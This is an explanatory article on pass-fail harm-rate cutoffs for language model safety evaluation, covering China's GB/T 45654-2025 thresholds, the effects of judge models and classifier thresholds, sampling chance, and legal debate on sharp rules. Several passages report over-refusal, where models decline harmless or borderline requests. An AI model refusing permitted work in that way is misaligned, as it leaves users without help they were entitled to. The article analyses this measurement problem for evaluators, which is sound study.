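# Sharp pass-fail safety cutoffs for language models, and the alternatives to them

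## How a pass-fail safety gate works

A pass-fail safety gate is a rule for deciding which language models to accept. Almost any language model will sometimes write something it should not, such as working instructions for a weapon or a private person's home address. So before a company releases a model to customers, or a regulator allows it onto the market, someone tests how often it gives harmful responses. The gate rejects every model whose rate of harmful responses is above a fixed cutoff. The remaining models are then compared on usefulness, and differences in their harm rates no longer matter.

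A pass-fail rule is easy to state and check, and a developer can't get a dangerous model through by showing that it does everything else well. The rule also gives some strange results, which the two numbers it uses help explain.

### The harm rate

A model's harm rate is the share of its responses on a safety test that a judge labels harmful. Evaluators send the model a set of test prompts, and the judge labels each response harmful or harmless. If the judge labels 19 of 1,000 responses harmful, the harm rate is 1.9%.

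Evaluators use most of their judgement in choosing the prompts and deciding how to label the responses. They usually pick prompts that invite a bad response, because ordinary requests would produce too few failures to count. A harm rate of 1.9% on such a test therefore does not mean that 1.9% of everyday conversations go wrong. A cutoff is meaningful only for a particular test, since a model with a 3% harm rate on a hard test may well be safer than one with 1% on an easy test.

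The judge that labels each response can be a person, a list of forbidden keywords, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a judge model (a second language model that reads the response). Judge models can label thousands of responses cheaply, but they are far from perfect. *SAGE* (2026), a study of safeguards for generative AI, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score 39 examples from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The rubric included refusal, how specific and usable any harmful content was, and helpfulness on innocent requests. The median of the three models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.578 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and the study required at least 0.50 before relying on the judges.

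So the judges themselves passed a pass-fail check, though they still disagreed a good deal. That much disagreement may be tolerable when comparing averages, but it is more worrying when a single response can decide the result. A rubric of this kind also measures degrees of harm, so someone has to set another cutoff for how bad a response must be before it counts toward the harm rate.

### The helpfulness score

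A helpfulness score measures how well a model fulfils users' legitimate requests, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Evaluators give the model ordinary tasks, such as summarising a contract or finding a bug in code, have people or a judge model grade the results, and average the grades. Methods vary a lot, so a score of 70 on one set of tasks can't be compared directly with a 70 on another.

Evaluators need this second number because a model can get a low harm rate by doing very little. A program that returned the same apology to every prompt would have a harm rate of 0%. Real models refuse some harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal, and a safety test made up of dangerous prompts won't reveal it.

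*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that work with both images and text, split each model's non-harmful outputs into refusals and outputs that were safe without a refusal. It counted an output as a refusal if the surrounding system blocked the request or if the first 20 characters of the reply contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Of two models that are now older, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Google's Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful outputs were refusals. Its non-harmful rate alone therefore gave little idea of how it would treat an innocent request. The result doesn't prove that GPT-5 refused too much, because refusing is often the right response to a prompt written to elicit harm.

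The pattern also appears with text. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) compares language models on questions that touch China's content rules. One group of models was highly compliant because it refused ambiguous or borderline questions, which the researchers thought could limit its overall usefulness. Another group followed the rules and still gave satisfying answers. The two groups would be hard to tell apart by compliance alone.

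### Four models at the gate

A gate first excludes every model whose rate of harmful responses is above the cutoff, then ranks the rest on helpfulness alone. For example, suppose four invented models, A to D, each answer the same 1,000 prompts. With a cutoff of 2.0%, a model passes if it gives 20 or fewer harmful responses.

| Model | Harmful responses out of 1,000 | Harm rate | Helpfulness score | Result under the gate |
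|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1.9% | 62 | Pass, ranked second |
| B | 21 | 2.1% | 84 | Excluded |
| C | 4 | 0.4% | 70 | Pass, ranked first |
| D | 60 | 6.0% | 90 | Excluded |

Nobody should mind that C ranks above A. It is both less harmful and more helpful, and any sensible rule would put it ahead.

B is the awkward case because it gave two more harmful responses than A, a difference of 0.2 percentage points, but scored 22 points higher on helpfulness. Under the gate, those two responses outweigh any lead in helpfulness, since B's helpfulness score isn't used.

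If the judge had labelled just one of B's 21 harmful responses harmless, B would have passed with 20, and its helpfulness score of 84 would have put it in first place, ahead of C. A single label out of a thousand therefore decides whether B is excluded or ranked first. This is a cliff, a large change in verdict or score caused by a trivial change in harm rate.

Away from the cutoff, changes in the number of harmful responses have little effect on the result. C could go from 4 harmful responses to 20, five times as many, and still rank first. D's developer could remove 39 of its 60 harmful responses, nearly two thirds of them, and the model would still fail because 21 is above the cutoff. Under this rule, a developer benefits from reducing harmful responses only if the reduction changes whether the model passes.

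### A national gate: China's GB/T 45654-2025

China has a gate of this kind for chatbots and other generative AI services. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The English wording here follows *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

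An appendix to GB/T 45654-2025 defines "harmful" with unusual precision, listing 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from incitement to subvert state power to pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The remaining two risks apply only to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information or psychological counselling. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) interprets China's standards in this area as a response to the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A harm rate under GB/T 45654-2025 therefore partly measures political conformity and is not a general measure of danger.

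The provider of a service builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and refreshes it at least once a month. The bank has at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks to do with core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and have people judge the model's answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for a technical check with keywords or classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks (the standard's "qualified rate"). This means the harm rate can be at most 10%, so with exactly 1,000 questions, a model passes a check with 100 bad answers and fails with 101.

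Two further cutoffs deal with refusals. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and testers sample at least 300 from each. The second bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health, because a cautious developer would be most tempted to have the model refuse questions on these topics.

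| What testers measure | Smallest sample | Required result | Just passes | Just fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 900 | 899 |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by keywords or classifiers | 1,000 | At least 90% | 900 | 899 |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 285 | 284 |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 15 | 16 |

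The last two columns assume the smallest permitted samples. On the should-refuse questions, 285 refusals out of 300 is exactly 95%. With 284, the rate is 94.7% and the model fails. The standard doesn't define a refusal, and some answers partly comply and partly decline. Such answers are common enough that *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* puts partial refusals in a separate category. If a model gives 284 clear refusals and one partial refusal, it passes only if the tester counts the partial refusal as a refusal.

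A good result on one measure can't make up for a miss on another. If a service misses any one of the expected results for model output, the verdict on that part of the assessment is "non-compliant". For example, a model fails if it refuses 16 questions it should have answered, even if it gives 1,000 clean answers out of 1,000 in both checks and 300 correct refusals out of 300. But a model with 900 clean answers in each check, 285 correct refusals and 15 mistaken ones passes.

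Helpfulness plays little part in the test. Providers must take technical measures to make answers more accurate and useful, but testers only check that the measures exist, and nobody scores the results. High-need services are a partial exception, because content that contains no gross error but cannot help the user counts as one of the 31 risks. Otherwise, the 5% ceiling on mistaken refusals is the only number that protects the user's interest in getting an answer. A program that apologises to everyone would fail because it would refuse all 300 questions, but the ceiling would not distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one. The test doesn't rank models, which makes sense for a regulator, who has no need to pick a single winner.

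The 5% ceiling on questions a model may decline during safety tests predates the standard GB/T 45654-2025. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* traces the ceiling, set by China's internet regulator, to guidance that came out in February 2024. The standard is based on a technical document from the same month.

### What force the standard has

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Under the National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), firms must implement mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the standard as not legally binding. But a recommended standard can become an obligation once a firm publicly commits to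 it. Firms must announce which standards they follow, their services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards, and they bear civil liability if the services fall short.

Registration probably matters more in practice. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment before public release (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). GB/T 45654-2025 is meant to support filing and registration, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto compliance benchmark for registering large models. A developer whose model refuses 284 times has not broken a law by that alone, but may struggle to register it.

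The document's numbers do not all have the same authority. The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the 95% and 5% figures and the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for Reference". Read literally, the main text is stricter than the appendix about mistaken refusals, because it requires a model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out unlawful content. Outsiders can't easily tell how firmly officials enforce any of this. CSET's translators say it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

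### Gates inside companies

Companies also set gates for themselves. A firm choosing a model for its customer service desk may drop every candidate above some harm rate and buy the most capable of the rest, which is how Model C was picked. Software teams also build gates into their release process, so that a new version cannot go out automatically if a test result falls short. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) presents such a check for the European Union's AI Act, which requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a figure. The provider subtracts the largest drop it has declared tolerable from the pass rate claimed in its own documentation, and uses the result as its threshold unless an outside floor is higher. With a claimed pass rate of 97%, a tolerated drop of 2 points and a floor of 90%, the threshold is 95%, so a version that scores 94.9% fails.

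### Two separate complaints

Model B's exclusion looks wrong to many people at first sight, but there are two different things they might be objecting to.

One complaint is that the verdict changes from pass to fail between 20 and 21 harmful responses, although the danger to users hardly changes. Even if A and B both scored 70 for helpfulness, it would be odd for 19 harmful responses to pass and 21 to fail. The complaint applies only to models near the cutoff, so it doesn't apply to D, which gave 60 harmful responses.

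The other complaint is that a model's helpfulness is ignored once it fails the gate. Both B's and D's developers can make this complaint. D has the highest helpfulness score of the four, but the gate places it below a program that only apologises, because that program passes. A rule's exchange rate is the gain in helpfulness it accepts in return for one more percentage point of harm. Under the gate, no gain is large enough to make up for harm that takes a model over the cutoff. Below the cutoff, extra harm doesn't affect the ranking, so a model with 20 harmful responses and a helpfulness score of 71 would rank above C, which has 4 harmful responses and a score of 70.

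A person can hold either complaint without the other. A hospital might believe that no amount of helpfulness makes up for a harm rate above 2%, and still be uneasy about rejecting a model over one disputed label. A software company might accept a sharp cutoff because it has to draw the line somewhere, but want a way to admit an exceptionally useful model that fails it. The two complaints need different remedies. Graded bands, for instance, can replace one large jump with several smaller ones, but if every model in a safer band outranks every model in a less safe one, greater helpfulness still can't move a model ahead of those in a safer band.

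## Measuring how much the cutoff decides

Anyone who runs a pass-fail gate can check how much the exact cutoff affects which models pass. The check requires the models' test results and, for the last step, their saved responses.

1. Sort the models by how far their harm rates lie from the cutoff.
2. Move the cutoff up and down in small steps and count the verdicts that change.
3. Subtract the best admitted model's helpfulness score from the best excluded model's. If the result is positive, it is the helpfulness lost to the gate.
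4. Label the same responses again with another judge model, or with a stricter or looser threshold for the same judge, and repeat the count.

For example, with the cutoff at 2.0%, model A is 0.1 percentage points below it, B is 0.1 above, C is 1.6 below and D is 4.0 above. The smallest useful change to the cutoff is one response, or 0.1 points on a 1,000-prompt test. Lowering the cutoff to 1.8% excludes A but leaves C in first place. Raising it to 2.1% admits B, which replaces C in first place. Each change alters one model's pass-fail result, but only the second alters which model a customer would buy, so changes in first place are worth recording too.

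The 2.0% cutoff loses 20 points of helpfulness, because D scored 90 and C scored 70. Only part of that loss depends on the cutoff's exact position, since D gave 60 harmful responses and would fail at any cutoff near 2%. A 2.1% cutoff would admit B and reduce the loss to 6 points. So 14 of the 20 points come from setting the cutoff at 2.0% instead of 2.1%, and the other 6 come from having a strict cutoff at all.

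### Twenty models from 2025

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models that are now old, but their scores show well how a cutoff behaves. The prompts were designed to make each model break one of ten written policies, on subjects from self-harm to copyright, and a judge model marked every response safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 of the original 250 prompts because the judge had applied the policies to them inconsistently, which left 226 responses per model.

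The published figures are safety scores averaged over the ten subjects, and subtracting them from 100 gives harm rates. Contreras set no cutoff, so suppose a buyer had chosen 15%. These are the seven models with the lowest harm rates:

| Model | Harm rate | Cutoff 14% | Cutoff 15% | Cutoff 16% | Cutoff 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
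| Nova Premier | 14.4% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT 4.1 | 14.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 14.7% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 16.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Nova Lite | 21.2% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Five models pass at a cutoff of 15%. If the cutoff is tightened by one percentage point, three of them fail, and if it is tightened by two, all five fail. If it is loosened by one point, no additional models pass.

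The exact cutoff would have mattered much less if the buyer had chosen 20%. Six models pass at that level, and the same six pass at any cutoff from 17% to 21%, because no model scored between 16.9% and 21.2%. How much a cutoff decides therefore depends on where the models' scores fall. A few new models scoring near the cutoff can make a previously stable result sensitive to its exact value, so the check needs repeating whenever the list of candidates changes.

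The three models that fail at 14% miss narrowly. One response moves a model's average by 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the five leading models, which are within 0.9 points of one another, are about two responses apart. A person who reviewed 226 responses from across the 20 models, without seeing the judge's labels, agreed with the judge on 93% of them. At that rate, a reviewer would disagree with about 16 of any one model's 226 labels, far more than the two responses that separate the leading models.

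Contreras also ran a statistical test that found no significant difference between any two models, even between the safest, at 13.8%, and the least safe, at 47.6%. The test could easily miss real differences because it used only ten averages per model, one for each subject, and the subjects varied enormously in difficulty. A 34-point gap over 226 prompts is much too large to be due to chance, though the gaps among the top five models could be.

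The study has no helpfulness scores, so a buyer would need a second source to work out the helpfulness lost.

### The part played by chance

Moving the cutoff roughly imitates running a second test. If evaluators drew 1,000 new prompts, models A and B would probably not give exactly 19 and 21 harmful responses again.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that A's true harm rate, over all the prompts the evaluators might have drawn, really is 1.9%, and that B's is 2.1%. The number of harmful responses in a new test then follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. A model with true harm rate p passes if it gives 20 or fewer harmful responses, so

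P(pass) = the sum, for k from 0 to 20, of C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k)

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of 1,000. With p = 0.019 the result is 64.8%, and with p = 0.021 it is 47.0%. A would fail more than a third of the time and B would pass almost half the time. If the two models' results are independent, a new test repeats both original verdicts in only 34% of cases, and in 17% it reverses both, so that B passes and A fails. C and D would almost never change places with anyone.

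Near a 2% harm rate, the standard deviation of a 1,000-prompt result is about 0.44 points. Two standard deviations either side of the cutoff span 1.1% to 2.9%, and the verdict on any result in that range could plausibly change with new prompts. Larger tests narrow the range slowly. B would fail 95% of the time only on a test of more than 55,000 prompts.

Retesting makes things worse if the developer can choose which result to submit. With three independent attempts, B passes at least once 85% of the time. A gate therefore needs a rule, set before anyone sees a result, about how many attempts count.

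All this assumes the evaluators use new prompts each time. Rerunning the same 1,000 prompts would give steadier counts, but the evaluators would learn only about those prompts.

### Changing the judge

Using more prompts does not correct for a judge that is consistently strict or lenient. Zhang (2026) measured how much a judge's strictness depends on the wording of its instructions in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 versions defined harm as specific and actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour.

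Zhang did not apply a cutoff, but the published harm rates show what would have happened with one at 5%:

| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Passes out of 12 at a 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 |

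Three of the six verdicts depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. DeepSeek V3 has the widest range, 24 points, but fails under every wording. GPT-4.1 has the narrowest range, but it is so close to the cutoff that it passes under some wordings and fails under others. At a cutoff of 15%, four verdicts would depend on the wording, including DeepSeek V3's.

Some of the differences in wording look trivial. One version called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another a "seasoned content safety specialist". The two also differed in a few other phrases, and Kimi K2.5's harm rate was 3.9% under the first and 12.1% under the second. Zhang had no human labels to compare with the judge's, so nobody can tell which wording gave the more accurate rate.

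The effect of wording also depends on the subject of the requests. Across all six models, the harm rate on copyright requests differed by 39.6 percentage points between the most lenient and the strictest wording. On chemical and biological requests it differed by 4.3 points, which is still large relative to the average harm rate of 5.5% for those requests.

Replacing the judge model can shift every result at once. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, had two judge models label the same 15,822 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 53.6% of them harmful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 50.0% harmful. The two judges put the tested models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.981), so either would work for ranking them. The choice of judge matters for a fixed cutoff, because a model that is two points above the cutoff with Claude as judge may well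 be below it with Gemini.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models give more harmful answers in languages other than English. Overall they did, whether GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 judged the answers. But the two judges would have given opposite results under a 50% cutoff when models were instructed to answer in English. GPT-4o judged 50.3% of those 1,448 answers harmful, which would have failed, while GPT-5.5 judged 48.7% of the same answers harmful, which would have passed.

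When an organisation replaces its judge model, it in effect moves its cutoff, even if the number in its policy stays the same. Before switching, it should have both judges label the same set of old responses, then either adjust the cutoff or acknowledge that the rule has become stricter or looser.

### The cutoffs inside the harm rate

The labels used to calculate a harm rate also depend on a cutoff, which is a number when a classifier does the labelling. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses the score at which the label changes from harmless to harmful, usually 0.5. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) varied this cutoff for three models on a safety test in Southeast Asian languages and English. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of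 texts it flags that are harmful. Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B both did best at a cutoff of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. Results for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, hardly changed with the cutoff, and it tended to flag too many texts.

An evaluator who followed these results and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would label more of the same responses harmful. Models near the gate's official 2% cutoff could then fail, even though neither their behaviour nor the cutoff had changed.

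Trying several thresholds doesn't always expose a doubtful label. Tasawong and colleagues had four people label each item in one part of their test, and marked it "sensitive" when there was no clear majority. The annotators disagreed, for example, about criticism of Thailand's royal family. All three models often scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, whereas a well-calibrated classifier would score them near the middle. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't change the label of an item scored 0.95, however much people disagree about it. The researchers also had to classify the sensitive items as safe or harmful for their main results, and they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

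The threshold has more direct consequences when the classifier is part of the product. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put the classifier Jev in front of a small language model to block dangerous requests. They used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

Raising the system's threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 increased the share of harmful prompts it answered from 2.4% to 4.6% and reduced the share of harmless prompts it refused from 10.8% to 4.0%. Only the lower threshold would meet a 3% limit on harmful prompts answered, and only the higher one would meet a 5% limit on mistaken refusals, like the one in GB/T 45654-2025. No single threshold is best on both measures, and one that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned the system on part of their data to refuse at most 10% of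 harmless prompts, it refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the rest.

The researchers also build a less obvious cutoff into their figures by counting any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure. One of them read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that six were harmless.

Sometimes a later user of a test adds the inner cutoff. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its creators sorted responses into four levels. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, uses a version that records only 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell how far an incorrect response was from being correct.

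### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses in one of two categories. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a published usage policy. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

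Adding levels of severity doesn't get rid of arbitrary lines, and an unexplained boundary between "moderate" and "severe" is open to the same complaint as a cutoff at 2%. But leaving severity out means counting very different harms as equal. Yu and colleagues studied the damages that American courts awarded for copyright infringement from 2011 to 2020. On a logarithmic scale, the range within two standard deviations of the typical award ran from about $345 to $2.9 million. A yes-or-no count would add one for a response that led to an award at either end of that range.

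A plain harm rate also ignores how often users make each kind of request. To estimate how many failures would occur in practice, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse by the share of real queries on that subject. The refusal rates came from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares of real queries came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, the calculation works out as follows:

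| Subject | Harmful prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model did nearly as badly on violence as on sexual content, but the estimated number of failures is almost ten times higher for sexual content because users ask for it much more often.

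This recalculation can change the order of the models only across several subjects, because within one subject it multiplies all their failure rates by the same number. Claude 3 Opus failed to refuse 14.9% of prompts on average over the four subjects, and Meta's Llama 3 8B failed to refuse 17.1%. A cutoff at 15% would therefore admit Opus and exclude Llama, even though the estimated failures add up to about 20 per 1,000 queries for Opus and 14 for Llama. Opus has more expected failures because it was weaker on sexual content, the most common subject.

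These estimates are rough because WildChat users are not a representative sample of all users, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. The recalculation also doesn't account for severity. In Haiku's case, a gate based purely on the frequency of harm would give sexual content a thousand times the weight of self-harm, which few people would want.

### When a stable verdict is still wrong

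A pass-fail verdict can stay the same under every cutoff and judge tried and still be a poor guide to a model's safety, because varying the cutoff and judge doesn't show whether the test itself is valid.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that scores models on five tests. One of them, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, so each response is worth one percentage point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results for six models, where 1 is the best possible score. On SimpleSafetyTests, the scores range from 0.92 to 1.00. All six models would pass at a cutoff of 0.90, 0.85 or 0.80, so moving the cutoff between these values would reveal no problem. On HarmBench, however, xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47, while GPT-5 scored 0.98. SimpleSafetyTests had become too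 easy to separate these models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page now marks it as saturated.

The choice of test can also reverse a result. R1 beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleSafetyTests by 0.98 to 0.97, a difference of one response, but lost to it on HarmBench by 0.47 to 0.65. Even versions of a test with the same name can measure different things. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original benchmark disguises its requests with 16 methods of attack, while HELM sends them directly and uses a different classifier to judge the replies.

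The mix of subjects within a test matters in the same way. In Contreras's results, Claude Haiku 3.5 had the lowest harm rate of the 20 models, partly because it did less badly on its worst subject than other models did on theirs. If each model's average covered only its nine best subjects, Haiku would drop from first to fifth.

Evaluators can extend the check to some of these choices by removing one subject at a time or by rewording the prompts. Rewording matters because *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that using only one version of each request makes a model's safety look steadier than it is. But these checks can't reveal a danger that the test doesn't cover. Of the 210 tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 rely on single exchanges. A model that refuses a dangerous request at first but gives in after ten minutes of persuasion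 could pass such a test at any cutoff.

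## Deciding whether a sharp cutoff is worth keeping

Like safety gates, legal rules can have sharp cutoffs. Legal scholars have argued about them at length, because in criminal law crossing one can mean years in prison.

### The case for smooth rules

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls the link between an input and an output "smooth" if gradually changing the input gradually changes the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is "bumpy" if a gradual change sometimes does nothing and sometimes has a dramatic effect, as with an ordinary light switch. In Arkansas, for example, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A seller 1,001 feet away gets no extra time, and a seller 100 feet away is treated the same as one 900 feet away. A safety gate is bumpy in the same two ways, because the outcome jumps at the cutoff and changes in the input that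 don't cross it have no effect.

Kolber argues that hardly any theory of punishment supports such jumps. Retributivists think offenders deserve punishment in proportion to the seriousness of what they did, and seriousness doesn't jump at the thousandth foot. Consequentialists want to deter crime and restrain dangerous people, and dangerousness doesn't jump there either. A bumpy law therefore forces judges to round the right sentence to the nearest available one, so some offenders spend too much or too little time in prison. The argument carries over easily to cutoffs for language models. The 21st harmful response is no worse than the 20th, whether someone objects to such responses because each one wrongs a person or because together they raise the expected damage.

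A jump also magnifies mistakes about where the line belongs. Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that putting the line slightly in the wrong place makes the outcome only slightly wrong under a smooth rule but can distort it massively under a bumpy one. A buyer who writes 2.0% where 2.1% would have been right loses 14 points of helpfulness, the gap between C and B. If the rule instead deducted 10 points for each percentage point above the line, the same mistake would change B's score by one point. This matters because few people who set a safety cutoff could explain why they chose 2.0% over 2.1%.

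Wording a cutoff more vaguely doesn't make it less sharp. Kolber distinguishes whether a law is bumpy from whether it is a precise rule ("no driving above 60 miles per hour") or a loose standard ("no driving at an unsafe speed"). Either kind can carry a flat $100 fine, which is bumpy, or a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit, which is much smoother. An organisation that replaces "2%" with "an unacceptable level of harm" still has a sharp cutoff, but developers no longer know where it is.

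But a rule can look bumpy because the observer has left out a relevant input. Kolber gives the example of two equally drunk drivers, one of whom kills a skateboarder while the other gets home without hurting anyone. People who punish the first driver more may be responding smoothly to both recklessness and the harm done. Similarly, treating two models with similar harm rates very differently makes sense if they differ in another relevant way. B's extra responses might include working instructions for a nerve agent. Or a customer's insurance might lapse above a harm rate of 2%, so that the customer's losses jump at that point and the cutoff belongs there.

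### Obstacles to smoothing

Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, is often more sceptical than Kolber. She accepts that smooth rules would be better than cliffs but doubts that anyone can fully achieve them.

One of her reasons is that some outcomes are all-or-nothing. Courts can adjust a fine or a sentence by small amounts, but a person is either in prison or not, and even a short detention before trial is associated with worse results later in the case. Kolber agrees that the step from no nights in prison to one is much bigger than the step from 999 to 1,000. Releasing a model can also be all-or-nothing, because once a developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can copy them and nobody can take them back.

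Intermediate options often exist, but someone has to decide what they are worth. Rhode Island lets eligible offenders serve their time at home with electronic monitoring if they do so for twice as long. According to Eisenberg, every eligible person has chosen this since the programme began in 1989, which suggests that two days at home are easier to bear than one in prison. A company that admits model B only for a small trial, or only with a person checking its answers, must likewise decide how much restriction makes up for how much harm.

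Eisenberg's point about stigma is more worrying for anyone who publishes test results. In the United States, a person with a felony record can lose jobs and housing long after the sentence ends, and the same label can cover both drug possession and violent assault. Even if a judge fits the sentence to the crime, the label can make the overall punishment disproportionate. Likewise, if evaluators publish "fail" for both B and D, buyers may treat a harm rate of 2.1% like one of 6.0%. Publishing a graded score instead won't help much if buyers apply their own cutoff to it.

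Adding a middle category softens one boundary but creates another. The law has long placed killings under provocation between justified killing and murder, treating them as manslaughter. Traditionally this covered a man who killed on discovering his wife's adultery, but usually not a woman who killed a violent husband in his sleep, because she had had time to cool off. The position of the new boundary favoured one group of defendants. Anyone who adds a "borderline" grade to a safety test should ask who will end up just outside it.

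Many safety decisions are yes-or-no, which justifies having a boundary but not necessarily a gate, because the boundary need not depend on harm alone. A buyer could accept any model whose helpfulness score is at least 50 plus ten times its harm rate in percentage points. B would need 71 and has 84, so the buyer would accept it, along with C. A would need 69 and has 62, so the buyer would reject it. D would need 110, but the scale ends at 100, so no helpfulness score would be enough. This rule is still a sharp cutoff, since the buyer would reject a model that fell one point short, but it takes helpfulness into account.

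### Cost, notice and bargaining

Kolber concedes that bumpy rules have practical advantages. Deciding whether someone has crossed a line is usually easier than deciding how far past it they are. The economist Martin Weitzman gives a good example in a footnote to *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). It would be difficult or impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has adopted a given anti-pollution technology.

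Safety tests benefit less from this, because evaluators who count 21 harmful responses out of 1,000 already have the exact rate. But under the 2.0% gate, they can save prompts by stopping at the 21st harmful response, which for model D would take about 350 prompts on average. For C, they would have to continue until they had 980 harmless responses, which would take nearly all 1,000 prompts.

A published cutoff also gives developers notice of what they must achieve, but a published formula gives just as much notice. A cutoff makes results predictable only for models well away from it, because chance largely decides whether a model close to it, like B, passes. Kolber compares letting judges impose any sentence from 0 to 20 years with limiting them to between 5 and 15. The narrower range may make sentences more predictable, but Kolber doubts that this is worth much if they are less accurate.

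A stronger argument for sharp cutoffs is that they limit discretion. Limiting judges' discretion can reduce racial and other biases, so Kolber accepts that a bumpier rule may sometimes produce more accurate sentences. Companies have a similar reason to limit their own discretion, because a product team that wants to ship a model can always claim it is exceptionally useful. Under a cutoff that ignores usefulness, that claim can't change the result. Weitzman observes that a price an executive agency can adjust is more flexible than a limit set by a legislature, but may be more vulnerable to special interests.

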